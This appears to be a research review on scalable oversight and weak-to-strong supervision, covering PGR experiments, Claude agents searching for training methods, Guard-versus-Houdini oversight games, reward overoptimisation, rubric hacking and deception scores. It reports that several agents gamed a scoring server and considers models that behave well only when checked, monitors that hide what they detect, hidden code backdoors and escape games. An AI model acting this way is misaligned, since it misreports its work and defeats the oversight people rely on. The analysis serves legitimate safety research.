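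McAleese and colleagues came close to a counterexample. Their contractors and most of their examples came from the process OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and their critic model, CriticGPT, reviewed a large part of that training data. But they do not report that OpenAI trained a released model on labels made with CriticGPT's help. They say the ideal test would have been to compare models trained with and without such labels, but that this was too expensive.

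Less formal examples of AI assistance are easier to find. Sumner had copies of a model look for faults in the Bun rewrite. Bodkin and colleagues describe how Anthropic uses automatic reviews as a safeguard on work by AI agents, and quote an OpenAI researcher who says staff have "no choice" but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read another's output. None of these accounts measures whether the person approving the work judges it more accurately with this help.

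Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that a person supervises and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the results. They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent examiner without AI assistance, and must stop developing it if they cannot.

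## What happens as the model pulls further ahead of its supervisor

Most of the experiments so far test a supervision method at a single gap in ability, between one judge and one model. Developers would keep applying the method to stronger models while the human supervisors stay the same, so they also need to know how its results change as the gap widens.

### How much a larger student recovers

Burns and colleagues trained students of many sizes on each supervisor's labels and found a different trend in each setting. On language tasks, PGR rose with student size. It stayed above 20% even with very weak supervisors and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, it stayed low regardless of the gap between student and supervisor.

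PGR can fall even if larger students do no worse. Suppose a supervisor solves 30% of puzzles and every student trained on its labels solves 36%. For a student that would solve 45% with correct labels, PGR is 6/15, or 0.4. For a larger student that would solve 60%, it is 6/30, or 0.2, because the extra ability goes unused. The chess results looked roughly like this, with accuracy flattening as students grew and perhaps starting to fall.

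PGR can also rise while the loss grows. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on mathematics. The student wrote its own solutions, and a teacher already trained with reinforcement learning scored each token. In the table, the teacher has 0.5 billion parameters and scores 39.8%. The ceiling is the student's score after its own reinforcement learning. For the larger student, it is the score after training with a teacher of its own size, which gave nearly the same result.

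| Student | Score with the small teacher | Ceiling | PGR | Student's errors compared with the ceiling's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 73.6% | 0.64 | 1.5 times as many |
| 14 billion parameters | 77.7% | 87.3% | 0.80 | 1.8 times as many |

The larger student recovered more of the gap but, measured by error rates, fell further short of its own potential. It already scored roughly 72% before training, so training added only about six of the 38 points by which it beat the teacher. Some of the rise that Burns and colleagues saw on language tasks may also come from existing ability, because their largest models could do many of those tasks with only a few examples in the prompt.

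Bao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results, for teachers no larger than the student:

student's error = 0.97 × S^(−0.30) × T^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

S and T are the sizes of student and teacher in billions of parameters. With the same teacher, a student ten times larger makes about half as many mistakes, since 10^(−0.30) is 0.50. When the researchers left the largest student out of the fit, the formula still predicted its scores to within a point. Burns and colleagues had asked whether weak-to-strong results could be extrapolated in this way. It seems they can for mathematics in one family of models. But the largest of these models is only 28 times the size of the smallest, and the scores are each student's best during training, which a developer could identify only with the correct answers.

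Other work suggests that students improve more when they are larger and when the gap between them and their supervisor is smaller. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor also improved more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor. In the simplified regression models of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), the student is likely to beat its supervisor only once it is large enough, and the gain then levels off as the student grows.

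### Passing labels up through intermediate models

*Bootstrapping* replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. The weakest model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which then labels examples for the next. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate model sizes on chess puzzles, and accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of flattening. In preliminary experiments, the same method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

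The explanation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is that small steps help when PGR is higher for small gaps than for large ones, which was true only of chess. Suppose four models would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct labels, and the smallest is the supervisor. The table compares training the largest model directly on the supervisor's labels with passing labels through the other two models first.

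| PGR when the student is one size up | PGR when the student is three sizes up | Largest model, trained directly | Largest model, trained through the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 26% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 26% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 41% |

The top row resembles chess, and the bottom row shows how a chain could even do harm. The middle row is closest to reward modelling, and there a constant PGR still predicts a small benefit. Burns and colleagues found no benefit, perhaps because preliminary experiments could miss a small one. But the calculation also assumes that a student trained on weak labels teaches as well as an equally accurate model trained on correct labels, and there is now evidence against this assumption.

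Bao and colleagues ran eight chains of up to five models, and in every chain the final student scored lower than when the smallest teacher trained it directly. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 76.8% at the end of the longest chain with the ordinary method, compared with 77.7% with direct training. The gaps range from about half a point to 2.7 points and come from single runs, but they are all in the same direction. In one chain, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.0%, well above the original teacher's 39.8%, but the 3-billion-parameter student it trained did slightly worse than one trained by the original teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's extra accuracy probably came from knowledge gained in its own pretraining, which the larger student already had.

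Chains work better when new information enters along the way. In its chess experiments, *Trust Functions* passed labels from a 0.6-billion-parameter model up to a 14-billion-parameter model. Without a filter, the chain raised the final student's score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. With a filter that predicted which labels were right, it raised the score from 44.1% to 48.2%. The filters were trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the filtered chain used information beyond the weakest model's labels.

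Two earlier studies also found some benefit from intermediate models. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), using GPT-3.5 Turbo as an intermediate model limited but did not prevent the damage that weak supervision did to GPT-4o mini. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that intermediate models improved generalisation when the final student was Mistral-7B.

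The chain of students in bootstrapping differs from the chain of evaluation assistants in recursive reward modelling in how often people make judgements. In bootstrapping, every model does the same task, and people supply labels only at the bottom. If those labels favour code that is easy to read over code that works, only the later models' own knowledge can correct them. In recursive reward modelling, each agent helps a person judge the next one, so she makes new judgements at every level. She can correct a mistake from lower down if the helper's report reveals it. This gives her more chances to notice that training has gone wrong, but she has to keep making judgements as the chain grows.

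### Claude agents search for better training methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt to automate research on weak-to-strong supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 0.5 billion parameters, as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion, as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, the kind of judgement on which Burns and colleagues had found poor generalisation. The test included comparisons from datasets not used in training.

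Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels about which the teacher was confident
- drawing answers out of the student without the teacher's labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

The critique method belongs to scalable oversight, so the comparison covered both families. The best PGR from any of the four was 0.23.

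The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings and code, and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human result.

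Many of the successful methods got most of their information from the student. One that reached 0.93 worked in four stages:

1. A probe searches the student's internal activations, without using labels, for a direction that could represent which reply is better. The weak labels decide only which end of that direction means "better".
2. The student trains mostly on comparisons where the probe and the teacher agree.
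3. The method makes small random changes to some of the student's weights and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and consistent. If the student gives reply A a 90% chance of being better, it should give A the same chance when the replies appear in the opposite order.
4. It combines the predictions of 16 students trained in this way.

Another method, which reached 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of comparison and combines its label with the student's own estimate. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on similar comparisons, Bayes' rule lowers A's chance only to 73%. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 31%. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, and the method then repeats the correction using the improved student.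 Burns and colleagues' confidence loss did not distinguish between reliable and unreliable labels.

A third method, at 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation, partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label. Lang and colleagues' theory suggests this could work because a mistake surrounded by correct labels stands out.

The researchers next tried two of the methods on other tasks, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematics answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. It depended heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

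A developer might not get 0.97 on a new problem, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and so chose methods by their scores on the test. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out individual answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task, but even the agents that didn't game it used feedback based on correct answers. The search therefore shows that weak labels were enough to train this student well once the method was right, but not how to find the right method when no server can calculate a PGR.

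The trial on a production model was less successful. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied the Bayesian method to Claude Sonnet 4, using preference data and Anthropic's own training systems. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Bayesian method is described in Anthropic's summary as the agents' most effective, but according to the research post it was the one that had reached 0.78. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they drew those preferences out poorly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B.

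This result came from one method on one model, and the data and training systems changed along with the model's size, so it cannot show that weak-to-strong supervision gets worse with scale. The study also doesn't show that weak-to-strong supervision keeps working, because its teacher and student were both small and differed eightfold in parameters. Wen, Qiu and colleagues add that methods using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on these models but might work on more capable ones. A search on small models could therefore reject methods that are needed for large ones.

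### When several steps of oversight beat one

For chains of overseers, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a numerical model based on Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which oversees, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between their ratings:

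P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. These ratings measure skill in one game, so the researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a player has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

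A trusted Guard could oversee a much stronger model directly, or it could oversee a slightly stronger one that becomes the Guard for the next. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Let L be the Guard's lead, the rating advantage it has over a Houdini of equal general ability. If both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability, the chance that n equal steps all succeed is:

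P = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − L)/400))]^n

The table applies this to a gap of 1,000 points.

| Number of steps | Success if the Guard has no lead | Success if the Guard has a 500-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 44% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 39% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard, but it has to win all of them. If the Guard has no lead, even a tiny step is close to a coin toss, so extra steps only add chances to lose. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in this case if the two sides' skill rises equally fast. When the Guard has a lead, a few steps help a great deal, but after that the added risk outweighs the benefit. The Guard would have a lead on a task where judging is easier than deceiving, so the case for recursion again depends on how hard the task is to judge.

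The researchers estimated the ratings by having language models play four games. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard tries to find it. In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden killer among them, and in Wargames, an AI system tries to escape its developer. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

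Debate's result of 51.7% is barely above chance, and it looks much better than the others only because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. The trend in the ratings was more encouraging, since more capable judges did better while more capable debaters did not become harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, a Houdini's rating rose faster with general ability than a Guard's, but this was because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, though they hid them no better.

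Engels and colleagues ran only single games and calculated the results for chains, assuming that success at one step does not affect the next. They also prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to. They count a model as a trustworthy Guard once its own overseer has won, but catching a model in a game is not the same as training it to be trustworthy. The percentages are therefore better for comparing games and numbers of steps than for predicting how often real oversight would succeed.

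Experiments with real judges suggest that treating the gap between judge and model as a single quantity is too simple. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A widening gap could therefore make a critic more useful, as long as the judge can still check its claims.

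The best form of help may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers, this method did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. Human judges may also respond differently from AI judges with similar weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases its finding on experiments that kept the debater the same and measured each judge's accuracy before the debate. If this holds more widely, ratings based on AI judges could underestimate how much debate helps people.

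### A budget of four orders of magnitude

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike made a rough guess at how the methods might together handle models with 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level one, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He divided it as follows:

- one order of magnitude from ordinary weak-to-strong supervision, as a cautious assumption
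- at least one or two because judging is easier than producing
- the remaining one or two from scalable oversight or other techniques.

The evidence is strongest for weak-to-strong supervision, though it varies by task. With the confidence loss and a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5-level performance on the language tasks, which is probably well over an order of magnitude above the supervisor. The PGR of about 10% in reward modelling is much less reassuring. Anthropic's agents nearly closed the gap between two small models on preferences, but its production trial found no clear gain.

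The main estimate of the advantage of judging over producing is still the post's unsupported footnote about the workers who helped train InstructGPT. An advantage of two to three orders of magnitude, as estimated there, would be more than the budget needs. Nobody has measured the oversight part in units of compute. Engels and colleagues measure gaps in Elo points and do not report how many points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute.

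The budget also assumes that the three gains add up, which they may not. In Sang and colleagues' experiment, less than a third of the improvement in the supervisor's labels carried over to the student.

Leike himself calls pretraining compute a poor measure of ability, because models and people are good at different things. GPT-4 could beat anyone at trivia but would lose to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperformed alignment researchers at every relevant task might therefore be far better than them at many others, and more than four orders of magnitude away. Reinforcement learning has since made the measure even less useful, because it can greatly improve a model's reasoning without more pretraining.

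### What each approach costs

Weak-to-strong supervision needs the least human work, because people label one set of examples and developers can reuse those labels to train larger students. More labels may not help, however. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues for an intermediate number of weakly labelled examples, and cites experiments in which adding more eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than its teacher. Without correct answers to check against, a developer would have trouble telling when to stop adding examples.

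Filtering the labels as in *Trust Functions* takes little extra compute, because the filter uses activations the teacher already produced while labelling. The main burden is obtaining problems with known answers.

Training a student to copy a weak teacher's solutions can be a mistake when the student is much stronger. A developer might do this to save money, because the teacher writes its solutions once instead of scoring new ones throughout training. Bao and colleagues tried a short period of copying before the usual training. With the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, copying lowered the best score by 6.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter student, 15.7 for the 7-billion and 19.4 for the 14-billion.

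Decomposed oversight needs new human judgements at each level. If training each agent takes 5,000 ten-minute judgements, one level requires about 830 hours of work and three levels require about 2,500, even with only one kind of helper per level. A bootstrapped chain of the same length would need only the first 830 hours, though developers would still have to train every model in it.

The number of model calls depends on whether helpers share their work. If every evaluation calls five helpers, and each helper calls five more, three levels take 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 calls. Recursive reward modelling avoids many of these calls because a trained helper can answer without calling the helpers that assisted in its training. In the recursive critiques that Wen and colleagues tested, both critics at each level read the same earlier work, so each extra level adds only two critiques.

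A developer may not need many levels or rounds. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change in the judge's performance. A single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation, at least for code and logic problems whose answers a program could check.

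## Whether the learned judgement survives optimisation and deception

Most of the experiments so far measure how accurately a judge or reward model assesses a fixed set of answers. But training changes a model's answers to raise the reward model's scores, so exploiting an error too rare to matter on a fixed test can become the surest way to score highly.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every sound answer. On a test with random pairs of answers, this lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a developer generates several answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will be flawed 0.4% of the time with four answers and 63% of the time with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it makes high-scoring answers more common and then searches among them for ones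 that score even higher.

### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores, using reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

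As optimisation went on, the true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The curves were:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. With best-of-n, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1 when the model chooses among about 150 answers and falls to 0.75 when it chooses among 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then successfully tested it on values up to 60,000.

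Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The researchers compared only two language model sizes. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, so it did not exploit the reward model sooner. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance.

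Ordinary random noise cannot explain the fall in true reward. If each score were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing high scores would partly select for high noise, but the true reward would still rise. The reward models' errors must have been more structured, as a weak supervisor's errors are.

Overoptimisation also occurs when models are trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true reward.

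More recent work asks how much preference data can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. The predicted dependence on M fitted the experiments closely, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models.

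The pattern held when the researchers randomly changed about a third of the labels. They did not test consistent errors. If a supervisor always misses the same flaw, more comparisons from that supervisor would not teach a reward model to detect it, so the formula probably overestimates how well weak labels work.

### Weak-to-strong reward models under pressure

When Burns and colleagues published their results, Leike listed whether weak-to-strong reward models are robust to optimisation as an important question the team had not studied. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) partly answer it in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* by testing such models on unfamiliar data. Their tests are relevant because optimisation also produces answers unlike those the reward model trained on.

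Their supervisors were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and their students had 8 billion. The researchers trained each student on weak labels from one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested it on that dataset and on others about the same quality. With ordinary weak-to-strong training, students fell short of the strong ceiling by an average of 1.0 point on the familiar dataset and 6.4 points on the others. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The rest came from the change of dataset and would have remained even with correct labels.

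Keeping the student's internal activations close to those of the original model reduced the gap on unfamiliar datasets to 5.5 points. Le and colleagues also report that this improved the choice among four candidate answers (best-of-4). But best-of-4 applies very little optimisation pressure, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with about 10 in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n test. Le and colleagues did not test whether the true reward would hold up under reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work.

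Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimise models against their step-level judges, but those judges had been trained on reliable labels for easier problems. The results therefore provide little evidence about a reward model trained on labels that contain a supervisor's mistakes.

### Training against a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about rewards that split an evaluation into criteria. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. An AI verifier decided which rubric criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models later marked the same answers, without influencing the training. The table gives the medical results for a weaker and a stronger verifier.

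| | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 92% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Result on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still improving at the end |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric on a 7-point scale | −2.26 | −0.95 |

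A verifier's agreement with the panel before training was a poor guide to its accuracy during training. The weaker verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria, but by the end of training most of the new credit it gave was for criteria the panel judged unmet. It accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited them with claims they did not make. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, and the mix of types was almost the same.

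The second problem was the rubric itself. Even with the stronger verifier, panel judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding something. This imbalance could plausibly explain the result, because it's much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. But Mahmoud and colleagues show only a correlation, ran each configuration once, and relied on AI judges for the comparison.

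Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and describes another method that randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests checking whether scores are consistent across rubrics, which could expose answers that meet a criterion's wording but not its purpose. Neither dropping criteria nor comparing rubrics would help with a quality that none of the rubrics includes.

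Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. With the weaker verifier, this difference stopped shrinking about when the panel's scores peaked. Developers could use this to decide when to stop training, but it measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot show whether the rubric is missing a criterion.

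A rubric is probably easier to repair than a weak-to-strong reward model that gives one score to a whole answer, because a person can read the criteria and see which ones an answer received credit for. None of these experiments trained the same model against both, so they don't show which would withstand more optimisation. Recursive reward modelling might do better than a fixed rubric if people keep judging new answers during training, since they could notice the padding and penalise it.

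### The leap of faith

Optimisation can exploit a reward model even if the model in training has no information about its supervisors. Leike's objection to relying on weak-to-strong generalisation concerns a model that has such information. Developers take a "leap of faith" when they use the method on tasks they cannot check, and a sufficiently capable model could identify those tasks.

Consider two rules that a student might learn:

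- do what the user wants
- do what the user wants whenever someone can check.

Both rules fit every correct label on a checkable task, so more of those labels would not favour one rule over the other. The student learns whichever rule training makes easier, and success on tasks with known answers cannot show which one that is. Ansh proposes testing models in fields that people can evaluate and that resemble the fields of interest, but acknowledges that a deceptive model could probably tell the two apart.

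Occasional checks that take a lot of work could reduce the uncertainty, and Leike's post allows that developers might sometimes manage one. If they could check a random 1% of difficult tasks, and the model couldn't predict which, a model that cheated on 100 of them would have a 63% chance of being caught at least once. But this works only for tasks that someone can check with enough effort, which excludes questions that nobody knows how to answer.

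### Students that fail where the supervisor is unsure

*Super(ficial)-alignment* looks for this pattern in small models. Its students learned from a weak supervisor to prefer harmless replies, while a second training signal worked against that goal. In one version, training rewarded the student whenever it preferred the harmful reply. In another, the student also learned from examples of helpful replies, which can conflict with harmlessness.

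The researchers then looked at test questions that the student answered correctly without the conflict and incorrectly with it. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%. Their *deception score* is:

deception score = new errors where only the strong model knows the answer / all new errors

The reward-modelling experiments used GPT-2 and OPT models. Scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. They rose as the gap between supervisor and student grew. The pattern also appeared in direct preference training, where the student was trained only on which reply the supervisor preferred, not on the supervisor's confidence. Training only on the supervisor's correct, confident labels did not help. Passing labels through an intermediate model lowered the scores somewhat.

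A positive score is not enough to show deception. If only the strong model knows the answers to 30% of the questions, errors spread at random would give a score of about 0.3. For one supervisor, the researchers compared the score with the share of such questions and found that the score grew faster than the share as students became stronger. This suggests that the errors were concentrated on those questions, but it doesn't explain why.

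The training loss could explain the first version more simply. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to the harmless reply. The extra reward for harmfulness has half the weight of the supervisor's label, so once the student prefers the harmful reply, the two signals combine into a target of w/1.5 for the harmless one. If w is 0.9, the target is 0.6, and training pulls the student back to the harmless reply. If w is 0.6, the target is 0.4, and the student continues to prefer the harmful reply. The target is 0.5 when w is 0.75, which is also the confidence at which the experiment counts the supervisor as knowing the answer. New errors could therefore concentrate where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student has learned nothing about what its supervisor knows.

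That calculation does not apply directly to the other versions, but their labels are also less reliable, or missing, where the supervisor is unsure. The labels would therefore do less to counter a competing goal in those cases. Students trained without any conflict showed a similar pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that wrong weak labels could have caused it.

The result is still a concern, because errors that collect where the supervisor cannot see them are dangerous whether or not the student intends them, and developers commonly train models for several goals at once. But the experimenters created the conflict between goals themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would develop a hidden goal and conceal it. They also left methods that train on the model's own new outputs, such as reinforcement learning, to future work.

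### Generalisation as one check among several

Developers can avoid the leap of faith by using a weak-to-strong reward model only to check a model trained under scalable oversight, as Leike suggests. This works best if they never use the reward model's scores in training, because the trained model then has no opportunity to adapt to the reward model's errors, and the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured does not begin. Developers could still undermine the check by retraining until some version passed, which amounts to best-of-n applied to models instead of answers.

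Leike also suggests treating weak-to-strong generalisation as one of many consistency checks on what a model claims:

- The model's answer to a whole task should match the result of combining its answers to the parts.
- Its behaviour should fit its own explanations and critiques.
- It should give compatible answers to the same question asked in different ways, especially when it cannot pass information between conversations.
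- Its claims should agree with those of copies trained by weak-to-strong methods on human labels.
- Its claims should fit what researchers find in its internal workings.
- Its statements should obey the rules of logic and probability.
- Its behaviour should follow its own interpretation of the written principles it has received.

A model that passes every check either tells the truth or is, in his words, "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new check makes consistent lying harder, and developers would need enough checks that even their best model couldn't manage it.

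The seven checks are unlikely to fail independently, because most of them compare the model with itself or with a copy. If they did fail independently, and each missed half of all lies, fewer than 1% of lies would pass all seven. But a false belief that the model sincerely holds could pass every check, and so could a lie that its copies also tell. Rewarding a model for passing would also train it to be consistent, which it can be without being truthful. The interpretability check may add the most, since it relies least on what the model says.

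### Would full elicitation prevent deception?

In his 2024 talk, Leike claimed that solving elicitation would also largely solve deception, or at least help a lot, which he called a bold claim. He gave three arguments for it but no experiments testing them.

His first argument is that better elicitation produces better reward models and monitors. If detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, a fully elicited monitor should catch an agent of similar size. This is plausible for a single suspicious action, and an agent that acts repeatedly gives the monitor more chances. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of five attempts 97% of the time.

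But the condition may not hold. In the Backdoor Code game that Engels and colleagues studied, detection was far from reliable against stronger opponents. Developers would also need to know that they had elicited the monitor's full ability on the cases they cannot check. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, it might detect the bad behaviour and still report none. Elicitation would then have to overcome the monitor's deception before the monitor could help prevent deception by the agent.

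The second argument is that a model using all its ability on the assigned task has none left for plotting. Leike concedes that a model could wait and turn against its developers only rarely, but says it would still have to use some capacity on every task to decide whether to act.

The amount of extra computation could be very small. For example, a model that reviews code already has to work out whether tests cover a change, so it would need little more to notice that nobody can check the change. Developers could not easily detect the loss in performance, because they would need to know how well the model would perform without it. If the reward favours convincing answers over correct ones, a model that uses all its ability to earn that reward may also deceive people more effectively. This seems the weakest of the three arguments.

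The third is the most practical. Developers who can elicit a model's abilities can also train a copy to deceive, then test whether their defences catch it. They know what they trained the copy to do, so they have the ground truth that is missing from ordinary hard tasks. The test can reveal defences that need improvement, but a defence that passes has caught only the kind of deception the developers thought to train, and a model that became deceptive by another route might behave differently.

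Better elicitation would therefore give developers stronger monitors and harder tests, but it would not show whether a model that performs well is also honest when nobody can check.

### Tests in which the model works against the method

Ansh proposes an adversarial test for models that may be deceptive. One team proposes a training or oversight method, and another prepares copies of the untrusted model that try to undermine that method. The first team must show that its method still performs well with those copies.

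A commenter on Ansh's post expects some scalable oversight methods to do well on this test, but thinks no weak-to-strong method can. The commenter therefore considers scalable oversight more reliable against models that subvert their supervision whenever they think nobody can evaluate the result, but cites no experiment to support this.

There is good reason to expect the two methods to differ. Weak-to-strong supervision adds no new evidence about the tasks the supervisor cannot judge, so the trained model can behave well on the labelled examples and differently elsewhere. Decomposed oversight tries to obtain new evidence by having people examine the work itself with help. A deceptive model would have to get past this examination, but the obfuscated arguments described by Barnes and Christiano show that it might succeed, and the helper may also be untrustworthy.

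Ansh himself warns that the test may be unfair to weak-to-strong methods. Some of them read a model's internal activations, and the opposing team would have no chance of defeating these unless it were free to shape the activations. A real deceptive model probably couldn't control its activations to that extent, so such a method might fail the test and still work in practice. He does not know how developers could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on deceptive models, but he does not think this rules out the approach.
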